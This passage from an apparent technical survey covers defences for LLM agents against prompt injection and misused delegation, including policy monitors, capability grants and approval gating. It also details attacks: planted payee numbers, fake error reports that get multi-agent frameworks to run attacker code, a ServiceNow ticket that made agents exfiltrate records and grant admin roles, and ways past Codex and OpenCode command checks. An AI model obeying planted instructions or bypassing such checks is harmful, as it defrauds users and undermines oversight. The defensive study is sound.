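A policy with this many conditions can also contradict itself. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a program that looks for such conflicts before anyone uses the policy. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the rule on prerequisites conflicted with the rule on forbidden combinations.

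### Whether the payee appears in a trusted source

To apply the third condition, the policy's author marks certain arguments as protected and sorts the agent's sources into trusted and untrusted. Trusted sources include the user's request and selected fields that the application controls, such as the account numbers in a supplier register. Untrusted sources include the text of emails and downloaded documents. AgentCap records the values each source supplies as the agent works, and it refuses a protected argument if only untrusted sources have supplied its value.

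AgentCap blocks the payment to the outsider because his account number appears only in his email. It can allow the payment to the merchant because that number is in the register, even if it also appears in an email. AgentCap doesn't need to detect whether the email contains an attack or whether the model has followed one.

The same rule blocks payment to a genuine supplier whose details appear only on an invoice. To pay that supplier, the user would have to include the account in the request or add it to the register. The rule also doesn't check that a trusted account is the right one for this payment. If planted text causes the agent to pay the courier instead of the cleaner, the check still passes because both accounts are in the register.

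*ToolFence* (2026) describes a stricter form of the rule. Before its agent reads any untrusted content, a separate model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and specifies where each sensitive argument must come from. It can require the value to match the request or to come from a particular field of a particular tool's output in the same session. For example, the payee could be accepted only from the account field of a register lookup, and an account number from another trusted source would be rejected.

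Both versions depend on which sources are trusted. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such policies, points out that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text written by an attacker. A supplier register is a poor source of account numbers if suppliers can edit their own entries.

### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues used for Progent, determines whether an attack succeeded by checking the simulated accounts and messages after each run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used a version with 97 clean tasks and 949 attacked cases. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which the attacker aims to cause direct harm or steal data. *NOMOS* (2026), which also builds checks for tool calls, reports that InjecAgent covers 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools. InjecAgent has no clean tasks,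 so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao made 51 from its user tasks.

Each benchmark was run with GPT-4o and with GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4's optional reasoning turned off. An attack counts as successful here if the attacker's action took effect, so these success rates aren't comparable with the attempt rates in Mellafe Zuvic's sweep.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without and with AgentCap | Change in utility on clean tasks |
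|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% | −5.9 points |

The drops in attack success are large enough to take seriously. The smaller differences in utility are harder to interpret because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once. The 3.1-point drop on AgentDojo's clean tasks is three tasks out of 97, and the 5.9-point drop on InjecAgent's is three out of 51, so another run could easily change those numbers.

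Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on the same AgentDojo cases. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of clean tasks and 59.64% of tasks under attack, while AgentCap completed 78.35% and 74.88%. AgentCap also had a lower attack success rate with both models. They attribute Progent's lower completion rates to policies that allowed only the argument values the policy writer had anticipated, which blocked legitimate calls with other values.

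That comparison favours AgentCap. Progent's model wrote a policy for each task as it arrived, whereas Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool schemas and descriptions of the user tasks. For InjecAgent, they also used its record of which tool each task legitimately needs. They didn't tune the policies to the attacks, since they fixed them before the runs and included no rules that matched particular attack texts. But an operator rarely has a full list of what users will request. The results show how well AgentCap works with carefully prepared policies, but not how much of the benefit comes from its checks and how much from that preparation.

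### Attacks that still succeeded

With GPT-4o, some attacks got through on both benchmarks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found three causes, and each has a counterpart in the invoice task.

Some attackers only wanted the agent to produce text. For example, planted text might make the agent tell its user that the merchant has changed banks, and the user might then update the register by hand. A monitor that checks tool calls would not stop this attack, because there is no call for it to refuse.

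In other cases, the attacker chose an argument that the policy didn't protect. An operator might restrict the payee but not the payment's reference field, where the agent could put confidential information. The remaining attacks supplied a protected argument through a field that the policy's author had forgotten to mark as untrusted.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao classify the last two causes as policy gaps rather than enforcement failures. The distinction helps an operator decide what to repair, but the attacker succeeds either way. *Agenra* makes a related point, that a monitor can't enforce a rule missing from its policy. AgentCap's policies were the same for both models, so the gaps were still there when GPT-5.4 scored zero. GPT-5.4 presumably didn't attempt the calls that would have exploited them.

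A policy can also miss conditions stated only in the conversation. If the user tells the assistant to pay the courier only after the parcel arrives, a monitor that receives only the payee and the amount has no record of that condition. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated shop, notes this weakness in Tool-Guard, which runs fixed checks on a call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results. The benchmark also includes Policy-Guard, which has a language model read the whole conversation before approving a call. That model can consider the user's condition, but it also reads whatever an attacker has put into the conversation. If verification fails with an error, Policy-Guard allows the call, whereas ScopeGate would refuse it.

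### Attackers who know the defence

Both benchmarks use attacks that predate AgentCap. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests have misled researchers before. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve defences that try to detect planted text or make the model resist it. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, they got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

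Persuasive wording does not change a deterministic monitor's decision, and repeated attempts help an attacker less than they do against a model. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. If a monitor allows payments only to a fixed list of payees, it blocks the hundredth payment to an unlisted account just as it blocked the first. The attacker has to find a harmful call that the policy permits, or influence whoever writes the policy.

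Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with an adaptive attack, telling a model why each call was refused and letting it try again. In 40 rounds the model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate denied them all. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. Forty rounds against a short list of accounts is an easy test for the monitor, and he says the result applies only to that attacker and that budget.

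The model that updates Progent's policy during the task is more exposed to attack. Shi and colleagues had already attacked it with little success. Narisetty and colleagues attacked it again, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer, and averaged three runs on part of AgentDojo. Without a defence, 25.8% of attacks succeeded. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and an attack designed to make the policy writer widen the agent's permissions succeeded in only 2.6% of cases.

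The adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because the wording meant to reassure the policy writer also made the instruction less forceful to the agent. The low figure could therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. One of the three groups of tasks had no successful attacks even without Progent. The protection also reduced this model's utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about fifteen times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach, and they describe their results as preliminary.

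*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents CoDA, which constrains agents built on diffusion language models. These models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word after another. With a reference policy supplied for each task, no adaptive attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four areas. When a language model selected the policy, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios, more than fixed attacks did, and in none of the scenarios in the other three areas. The enforcement was the same in both cases, so the banking failures came from the model's choice of policy.

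## Whether an agent can trust a request from another agent

In the invoice task, the finance sub-agent calls the payment tool because the assistant asked it to. A monitor can check that call, but many systems let one agent act on another's request unchecked, on the assumption that anything from inside the system is safe. There are good arguments for that assumption, and it works well in most conventional software.

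### The case for trusting internal requests

Before the finance sub-agent receives a request, a gateway may have logged the user in and scanned incoming text for attacks. The agents can prove their identities to each other, so an outsider can't pose as the assistant. ServiceNow, whose software runs help desks and other office workflows for large organisations, encrypts communications between systems and lets only agents with credentials interact with sensitive environments.

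An agent can most plausibly trust a request from another agent when one organisation controls them all. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this singular governance. They contrast it with agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and with agents on the open internet. Under singular governance, the organisation can itself change or stop any agent, and no agent works for a rival.

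Checking the same request repeatedly also has drawbacks. If five agents handle a task and each one checks the request, the user waits for five decisions. Someone has to maintain the policy in five places, and an update that reaches only four leaves the agents with conflicting rules. Later agents also tend to have less context. The finance sub-agent receives a list of payments but not the conversation in which the user explained why the cleaner's bill is higher this month, so it might refuse a payment the user wants.

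Trust between internal services can work in conventional software. A shop's order service, for example, requests card charges from its billing service by running code that a programmer wrote to turn orders into charges. A customer can change the amount by ordering more, but can't make the order service request something else unless the code has a flaw. Identifying the program that sent a request therefore reveals a lot about what the request can contain.

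### Why the sender's identity is not enough

An agent has no fixed code of this kind between the text it reads, which may include a stranger's email, and the requests it sends. A signature can prove that the assistant sent the list of payments, but not who supplied the account numbers on it. Surapani and colleagues therefore call authentication necessary but insufficient, and argue that a system should evaluate an orchestrator's requests instead of assuming the orchestrator is trustworthy.

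A check at the outer boundary doesn't solve this, because the assistant opens emails after the user's request has passed that check. Even if a scanner reads every email, one containing a new account number can look like normal business. Encryption between agents doesn't help either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that attacks can spread between agents without the attacker having access to their channels, because each compromised agent passes the attack on in its normal messages.

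Before acting on a request, the receiving system needs to know who sent it, on whose authority, and which inputs shaped it.

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for the planted payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request? | A signature or an authenticated connection | The assistant |
| On whose authority? | A grant that leads back to the user | Nobody's, since the user authorised payments only to approved suppliers |
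| Which inputs shaped it? | Provenance recorded by the host | An outsider's email |

A system that only authenticates the sender would accept this request. Refusing every request shaped by outside text would also fail, because the task includes paying the paper merchant's invoice, which is outside text too. Surapani and colleagues recommend considering authority and provenance together when an agent tries to act. The delegation chain determines what authority is available, and provenance determines whether the agent may use that authority on the basis of the content behind the action.

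Provenance is the hardest of the three to establish. A host can record which documents the model has read, but it can't determine which sentence led to a particular request. AgentCap instead matches an argument's value against recorded sources. This works for an account number but not for a decision such as which supplier to pay first.

### Eighteen models and a command from a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that refuse a harmful command will run it when another agent sends it. It covered 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models such as Llama 4 and Qwen3. The agents could run commands on a virtual machine. An attack succeeded if an agent installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of that machine.

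The command could reach the agent in three ways:

- **Direct.** The attacker typed the instruction to the agent.
- **Document.** The attacker hid the instruction in a document, which the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary user's question.
- **Peer.** One agent retrieved the poisoned document but had no tool for running commands, so it passed the command to a second agent that did.

Lupinacci and colleagues wrote six versions of the malicious prompt and tried each up to three times per model. They classed a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. They also report which prompts worked on which models, giving 108 prompt-model pairs for each route.

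| Route | Vulnerable models | Model and prompt pairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 all resisted the document attack, and Llama 4 also resisted the direct one. But all three ran the program when the command came from a peer agent. Users generally still received correct answers, so they had no reason to suspect anything.

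The 100% figure means that every model failed at least once, not that every attack worked. Comparing the paired prompts better shows how much the route mattered, and the effect varied widely between models. Llama 4 ran the program for none of the six direct prompts but four of the six peer prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4 ran it for one direct prompt and four peer prompts. Five other models, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini, failed slightly less often with peer prompts than with direct ones.

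### Whether the models trusted the peer

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models are less strict about requests from other agents, and say their design isolates trust between agents as the only relevant factor. But two other things changed along with the sender. The direct and document attacks surrounded the command with urgent or manipulative language, which may have caused some of the refusals, while the second agent received the command alone. That agent's standing instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, which made running the command look like its job.

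To isolate the effect of the sender, researchers would have to give the second agent the same bare command under the same standing instructions, once from a user and once from a peer agent. The result is still a warning to designers, because when one agent extracts a command from a hostile document and forwards it, the next model may see none of the wording that would have made the command suspicious.

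Lupinacci and colleagues also ran a smaller test with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing the general command tool with one meant only for testing network connections. The direct and document attacks still worked because the models put the attacker's command into the tool's input. The peer attack failed on all three models because the second agent took only the network address from the message. When the tool was a file-search program that could run other programs, the peer attack succeeded again on all three.

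A request from a peer was therefore not always the most dangerous kind. The outcome depended heavily on what the receiving agent's tool could do. The connection tester and the file-search program both sound harmless, so an operator who judged them by name would have missed the risk.

The rates were measured on models from mid-2025 and earlier, with deliberately simple instructions and no extra defences. They are a poor guide to how often a current model would run a command from another agent.

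### False reports that redirect a system

A sub-agent can also pass a hostile message up to its orchestrator. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with few changes to their default settings. The attacker controlled only a web page or file that the user asked the system to open, and planted text in it that imitated an error report.

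A sub-agent read the text and reported the supposed error to the orchestrator, which tried to resolve it and ended up assigning the attacker's code to an agent that could run programs. The sub-agent and orchestrator were both doing their normal jobs. Triedman and colleagues call the sub-agents confused deputies because they make the attacker's request look like output from a trusted agent.

A malicious web page got these systems to run the attacker's code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, and some combinations of model and orchestrator ran it every time. Previously known prompt injections almost never got the same systems to run malicious code. The difference suggests that testing whether an agent resists planted instructions reveals little about how the whole system will handle a planted status report.

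An orchestrator can't ignore such reports, because it needs them to recover from real errors. Triedman and colleagues also found that the attack worked in a system that called its agents in a fixed order, so removing the orchestrator's freedom to choose the next agent did not prevent the attack.

One agent's refusal also didn't necessarily protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. A file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment that it was a dangerous example nobody should run, and the agent that executes code ran it.

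### Evidence from 2026 models

The closest test on newer models measures whether an orchestrator trusts its sub-agents' advice, so it doesn't repeat the experiment with peer commands. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TrustFork, which gives an orchestrator four sub-agents, one with a harmful goal. The benchmark can also change the model name or family that a sub-agent displays without changing the underlying model. They ran 1,890 tasks with eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in 16 combinations of model and agent software.

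In one example, a user wants to free up disk space with a cleaning tool that someone has tampered with. The orchestrator assigns the job to a sub-agent falsely labelled as belonging to its own model family, and the tool deletes every cache folder. Another sub-agent checks the work only after the deletion. Across the benchmark, swapping the family labels made the orchestrator obtain the harmful sub-agent's response almost three times as often.

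When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful advice, the orchestrator still acted on the advice in 72.0% of cases, averaged across the 16 systems. The rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.0% for Kimi K3 in the same agent software. But Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs, out of 27,826 valid runs, in which a sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. Kimi K3 also had the lowest score for harm at the end of its tasks, so a high rate doesn't mean frequent damage. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts agreed well but not perfectly with experts' verdicts on a sample of 96.

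These results are evidence against using a second agent's opinion as the main safeguard. When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%. Of the three runtime defences Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the identity labels helped most consistently. Cryptographic authentication would stop an attacker from falsifying a label, but a correctly labelled sub-agent could still pass on harmful advice.

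How often current models would run a bare command from a peer remains an open question.

### ServiceNow agents that enlisted other agents

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described a similar weakness in Now Assist, ServiceNow's product for building and running agents. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research for online business software, found that one agent could enlist another to finish a task, even if nobody had placed them in the same workflow. Three defaults made this possible: the standard language models supported it, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and newly published agents were visible to their teammates.

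Costello set up a test with two agents that only an administrator could use. One read help-desk tickets and categorised them, and the other could read, create and change records. He then used an account with few permissions to create a ticket containing a planted instruction. When the administrator asked the first agent to handle that ticket, it got the second to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the ticket Costello had created. He could then use the low-permission account to read information that ServiceNow's access rules had denied it.

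In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The product did have access checks between agents. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, each agent has a list of the roles that may invoke it, and the system checks the requesting component's identity against that list. By default, an agent runs with the identity of the user who started the interaction. When the categorising agent enlisted the record agent, the system therefore checked whether the administrator was allowed to use the record agent, and the request passed.

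That check correctly identified whose account was in use. But nothing limited the agents to categorising one ticket, as the administrator had asked, and nothing took into account that the request to copy a record came from the ticket's author. The ticket's author was therefore able to use the administrator's authority, just as the user at Tymshare was able to use the compiler's.

ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow could reasonably reply that customers control the settings, but customers may not know that publishing two agents to one channel lets the agents work together.

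AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such behaviour, so it has an interest in publicising the problem. The AI Agent Index classes AppOmni's report as risk research rather than an incident. ServiceNow also patched a separate vulnerability in the same product line, as CyberScoop reported, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Costello recommended requiring human approval for tools that change records or send emails, and dividing agents into teams that each serve one purpose. He also advised against enabling a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. By April 2026, ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* listed controls including activity logs, a model that checks for prompt injection, and role masking, which limits the roles an agent can use while running as a particular user. If the record agent's mask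 had excluded the roles needed to read restricted tickets, the administrator's wider permissions would not have helped the attacker.

### The invoice request, accepted and then checked

Suppose the outsider asks for £1,800 by email and writes that the user has already approved the new account. The assistant adds the payment to its list with the note "approved by the user" and sends the list to the finance sub-agent.

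If the sub-agent accepts requests from the assistant, this is what follows:

1. It verifies the assistant's signature, which is genuine.
2. It checks the format of the list, which is correct.
3. It reads the note and has no reason to doubt it.
4. It pays £2,500 to the paper merchant, £1,500 to the cleaner and £1,800 to the outsider.

The total is £5,800, within the user's £6,000 budget. The log lists three payments requested by an authenticated agent, and the note makes the third look better documented than the others.

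Suppose that the sub-agent's host requires a grant for every payment, and the assistant supplies the £4,000 grant for the merchant and the cleaner. The sub-agent receives the same list and note. It pays the two suppliers, but the monitor, which never reads the note, refuses the third payment because the outsider's account isn't in the grant.

The sub-agent then reports one unpaid item to the assistant, and the host shows the user that item and the email it came from. If the account belongs to a genuine new supplier, the user can add it.

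The host has to impose the requirement for a grant. If the sub-agent's model decided when a grant was necessary, a persuasive note could lead it to make an exception for a particular payment.

### Messages carry information, grants carry authority

The second version follows a rule that a message may carry information but not authority. Hardy applied the same idea to his compiler when he proposed that a user should supply a capability for the output file, not just its name. For an agent that holds a grant G and receives a message m, the rule is:

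actions allowed with G after reading m ⊆ actions allowed with G

A message can influence which permitted action an agent takes, or whether it acts at all, but it can't give the agent new permissions. This applies to requests from whoever delegated the task, reports from agents working under it, and any claim that someone has approved something. A capability can be sent with a message, but software must verify it separately, regardless of what the message says.

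Under this rule, a grant to categorise one ticket would not have let the record agent in Costello's test open another, though a grant containing the administrator's full permissions would have. In the attacks on AutoGen and CrewAI, a user who only wanted to read a file could have granted permission to read it but not to execute code, and the false error report couldn't have changed that. If the user had asked the system to write and run code, the grant would already have included execution, so the host would have had to confine the code to an environment where it could do little damage.

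Lupinacci and colleagues' second agent is harder to restrict because its single tool could run any command, so permission to use the tool is permission to run them all. The operator would have to replace that tool with narrower ones before the rule could help much.

The rule also protects only what the grant specifies. If the finance sub-agent's grant didn't specify the payee, the account number in a message would still determine where the money went.

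### What the rule costs cooperation

Agents that follow the rule can still exchange findings, drafts, warnings and suggestions. When the grant already covers the work, the extra steps are issuing a token and checking it. In Dantuluri and Sundi's laptop tests, issuing a narrower token took about 5.4 microseconds, roughly twice as long as checking one. Running the issuer on another computer would add network delay.

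Two of the objections to repeated checks also become weaker. The monitor needs only the grant and the proposed call, so agents don't each have to maintain a copy of the company's payment policy. The finance sub-agent doesn't have to know why the cleaner's bill is higher or judge again what the user wants, because the grant already records what the user allowed.

Narrow grants cause more delay when a task needs more access than anyone expected. Suppose the finance sub-agent discovers an unpaid invoice from the courier. The assistant's own grant includes the courier, so it can issue the sub-agent a wider grant without asking the user, though this takes one more exchange. If the invoice is from a new supplier, the assistant has to ask the user, and when the agents run overnight, the invoice remains unpaid until the morning.

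Published tests don't measure well how much narrow grants disrupt legitimate tasks. Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation counted the actions available to a compromised sub-agent, but not the legitimate tasks interrupted. All 45 harmless actions in DelegateGuard's test fitted the grants provided. AgentCap's loss of utility on clean tasks is the combined effect of all its conditions. A better test would use tasks whose requirements become clear only partway through, and would count how many the agents finished and how often they had to interrupt the user.

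The rule also makes ServiceNow's agent discovery less convenient. Agents could still find one another, but an agent would need a suitable right to pass on before another could act for it. Putting agents in separate teams, as Costello suggests, is cruder because it also prevents harmless exchanges.

Some useful cooperation requires the receiving agent to have more authority than the requester. An employee who can't change accounts may still need an agent that can reset his password. ServiceNow supports such deputies with a dedicated identity called an AI user, whose roles stay the same whoever invokes the agent. To follow the rule, the operator could give each employee's agent a capability that only lets it request a reset of that employee's password. Someone would have to define each such service in advance, which is practical for password resets but much harder for unforeseen requests.

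## Internal calls that are not checked again

A grant protects the company's bank account only if every route to the bank passes through a check. Several routes inside one agent's software may lead to the same result. A coding agent can change a file with its editing tool, with a command in a shell (a program that runs typed commands), or by asking a child agent to do it. If a monitor blocks the editing tool but not the shell, the agent can still change the file despite losing a permission.

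### What a coding agent can do, and with whose help

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured this difference in OpenAI's Codex, the open-source agent OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, reading a file of credentials or deploying an application. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group of principals that could cause it, which might be the agent alone or the agent plus a user or second model that must approve the action.

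They explain the idea with a bank. A case handler with no access to payments can't compensate a client. If the bank gives the handler that access, one person can make the payment, and if it also requires a reviewer's approval, two people have to take part. Chen and colleagues use one measure for how much a system can do and another for how many principals it needs:

system authority = outcomes the system can reach ÷ 599

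authority separation = average size of the smallest group, over the outcomes the system can reach

They read the source code of fixed versions of the three products and tested the operations in controlled environments with made-up data and credentials. When an action needed approval, they gave it themselves, so an outcome counts as reachable if it can happen with the reviewer's consent.

The table covers all 13 configurations. Two pairs share a row because their results were identical.

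| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Unreachable | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval and Approve for me | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build and Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
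| Gemini, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that the approval modes can reach. Its main effect is to remove the reviewer from 279 of those 597. The agent can bring about 100% of the listed outcomes alone in this mode, up from 53%.

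OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary editing tool. Yet Plan and Build modes reach the same 537 outcomes, all without needing the user's approval. In Plan mode, the agent still has a shell, which OpenCode doesn't run in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach). The agent can also delegate to child agents that edit files directly.

Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 in Default mode to 76. Two modes with the same name therefore give very different protection, and a user could discover this only by checking what else the agent can use. The shell matters so much because commands run through this one tool can reach files, databases, network services and deployment systems.

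Gemini's optional model review leaves the number of reachable outcomes unchanged but adds a second model to almost every route, which is the opposite of Plan mode's effect. The exceptions are 11 outcomes that are complete before the review.

These figures show what is possible but don't measure how likely or harmful it is. Chen and colleagues give every outcome equal weight, and they count every reviewer as a full participant, even one who approves everything without reading it. They may also have missed some routes. Including those could only add reachable outcomes or reduce the number of principals needed, so a configuration may be weaker than the table indicates but not stronger.

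### Child agents that duplicate authority

A task split among several agents can look safer than one agent doing everything. To test this, Chen and colleagues also scored each principal separately. A principal earns 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one other principal, ⅓ if it needs two, and nothing if it can't contribute. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. For the main agent in Codex's approval modes, it is:

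(318 + 279 × ½) ÷ 599 = 0.764

A child agent created by Codex has the same permissions as its parent, and both score 0.764. Creating the child doesn't change the parent's score, because the parent can still act without the child's approval. If it needed that approval, its score would fall. In Gemini's Yolo mode, for example, adding model review lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

All four kinds of child agent in OpenCode's Build mode score 0.896, the same as the main agent, including Explore, whose stated job is only to look through code. Gemini's Generalist also matches its parent wherever the parent has a shell. Gemini's Investigator can cause only outcomes that involve reading, and it scores 0.115 without model review. A third Gemini child agent, CLI Help, scores zero.

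Copying a parent's authority doesn't break the rule of attenuation, since the child has no more than the parent. But every copy gives an attacker another agent to take over with planted text, with everything the parent could do. OpenCode's Plan mode does break the rule for permissions, because the main agent can create a child with an editing tool that the main agent lacks. The child can't achieve anything the parent couldn't already achieve through the shell, but if the shell were removed without restricting the children, the parent could still make edits through a child.

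*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes agent software that explicitly narrows a child agent's authority. The child runs with a copy of its parent's permission gate and a filtered list of tools. In a test with both protections on, the child couldn't carry out a forbidden action or see any of the five tools that might have let it escape its limits. With both off, it carried out the action and could see the tools. The test tried only one forbidden action, but it covers the case that OpenCode's design leaves open.

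### Sessions that stay open

An agent often keeps a shell or a database connection open between calls. The monitor may check the request that opens the session but miss what the agent does inside it. In the invoice task, the equivalent would be a bank that checks the first payment to the cleaner and then accepts any further instruction on the same connection.

Chen and colleagues found ways to bypass the command checks in both Codex and OpenCode. Some of the Codex bypasses involve sessions that the software has already admitted. The consequences of a bypass depended on whether another limit still applied. They tested eight file-deletion outcomes in Codex, five inside the project folder and three outside it. In the approval modes, the agent could complete the five inside the folder without the review that the command check was supposed to require. It still needed a reviewer for the other three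 because the sandbox stopped the open session from deleting those files.

OpenCode has no such sandbox, so getting past its check was enough to delete an outside file without the user's approval. In Full Access mode, Codex blocks a direct command of this kind, but the agent could still complete all eight deletions. Chen and colleagues reported the problems privately to OpenAI and OpenCode on 25 September 2026, which doesn't mean that either has confirmed them.

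An open connection can also make a label such as "read-only" misleading. In Codex's "Approve for me" mode, a model called the Guardian reviews the agent's requests and can run commands to inspect them. Its read-only profile limits what it can do to files, but not to everything else it can reach. It could cause 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. Most involved only reading, but 27 changed something, such as the state of a shell. In one case the Guardian undid a database's uncommitted changes through a connection that was already open.

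### Actions that run while another waits for approval

Many agents start several calls in one step to save time. Suppose an agent requests a payment to a new supplier, which needs approval, and a payment to the cleaner, which doesn't. The user sees that the task has paused, notices the unfamiliar supplier and rejects the whole task. The cleaner may already have the money, because the pause stopped only the call that needed approval.

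In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan found this behaviour in all five of the examined frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as an approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did.

This matters only if a model requests such a combination. Khan ran four models on three tasks chosen because they tend to produce it, and an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these and DeepSeek's model for none. On an independent benchmark of retail and airline tasks, the two models Khan tried mostly gathered information in parallel but made changes one at a time. The danger is therefore real, but it depends on which calls a model tends to request together, and operators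 should not treat that tendency as a safeguard.

Yu's Metis avoids the problem by settling every approval question in a group of calls before it starts any of them:

latest approval decision ≤ earliest start of an admitted call

The disadvantage is that a harmless read has to wait for the user too. Once the decisions are made, Metis runs calls in parallel if they don't interfere with each other. In 30 paired tests, running calls in parallel instead of one after another reduced the median running time from 26.0 to 14.1 milliseconds.

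Khan's solution, SoundGate, is a separate program that must permit every action with an outside effect before it runs. It holds an action that needs approval while reads and other work continue. With SoundGate, no action ran during a pause in any of the 1,200 runs. SoundGate protects only actions that developers have routed to it for approval, so the operator still has to decide that the cleaner's payment is one of them.

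### Where to put the check

Developers can check a call in a wrapper around each tool, in a gateway that all tools share, at the service that receives the request, or in the operating system. The choice affects what information is available to the check and what happens when someone forgets to add it.

| Place | What it can check well | What it misses | If someone forgets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around a tool | The tool's name and arguments | Tools without a wrapper, and other routes to the same result | The call goes through |
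| Gateway | All calls sent to it, under one policy | Calls that reach the service another way | The call goes through if the agent has its own credentials and connection; otherwise it fails |
| Receiving service | Every request that arrives, whatever route it took | The user's task and the source of the arguments, unless the request includes them | The service's default decides |
| Operating system | Network connections and access to files | Whether a permitted connection carries the right payment | The call fails, if the default is to deny |

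A wrapper is the easiest option to add because it doesn't require changing the framework. But if a team adds a refund tool and forgets its wrapper, refunds still work, so the mistake can go unnoticed. Khan's artefact includes a program that searches code for tools without wrappers, but it can't find calls that the code constructs as it runs or calls hidden inside other companies' packages.

Code that controls the agent's process can also disable a wrapper running in it, which is why Son (2026) argues in *Governed MCP* that a safety library running with the agent's privileges can't be a boundary. Planted text might give an attacker that much control if it gets the agent to run code, but not if it only changes a tool call.

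Son therefore put a gateway inside the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, of an experimental system called Anima OS. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gateway covered all of 123 paths from agents to the system. Son later rebuilt the test and replaced that claim with a count of 59 paths:

| Kind of path | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 governed, 3 read-only |
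| Registered agent tools | 20 | All governed |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 reach the gateway, 7 touch nothing it governs, 6 reach resources without a check |

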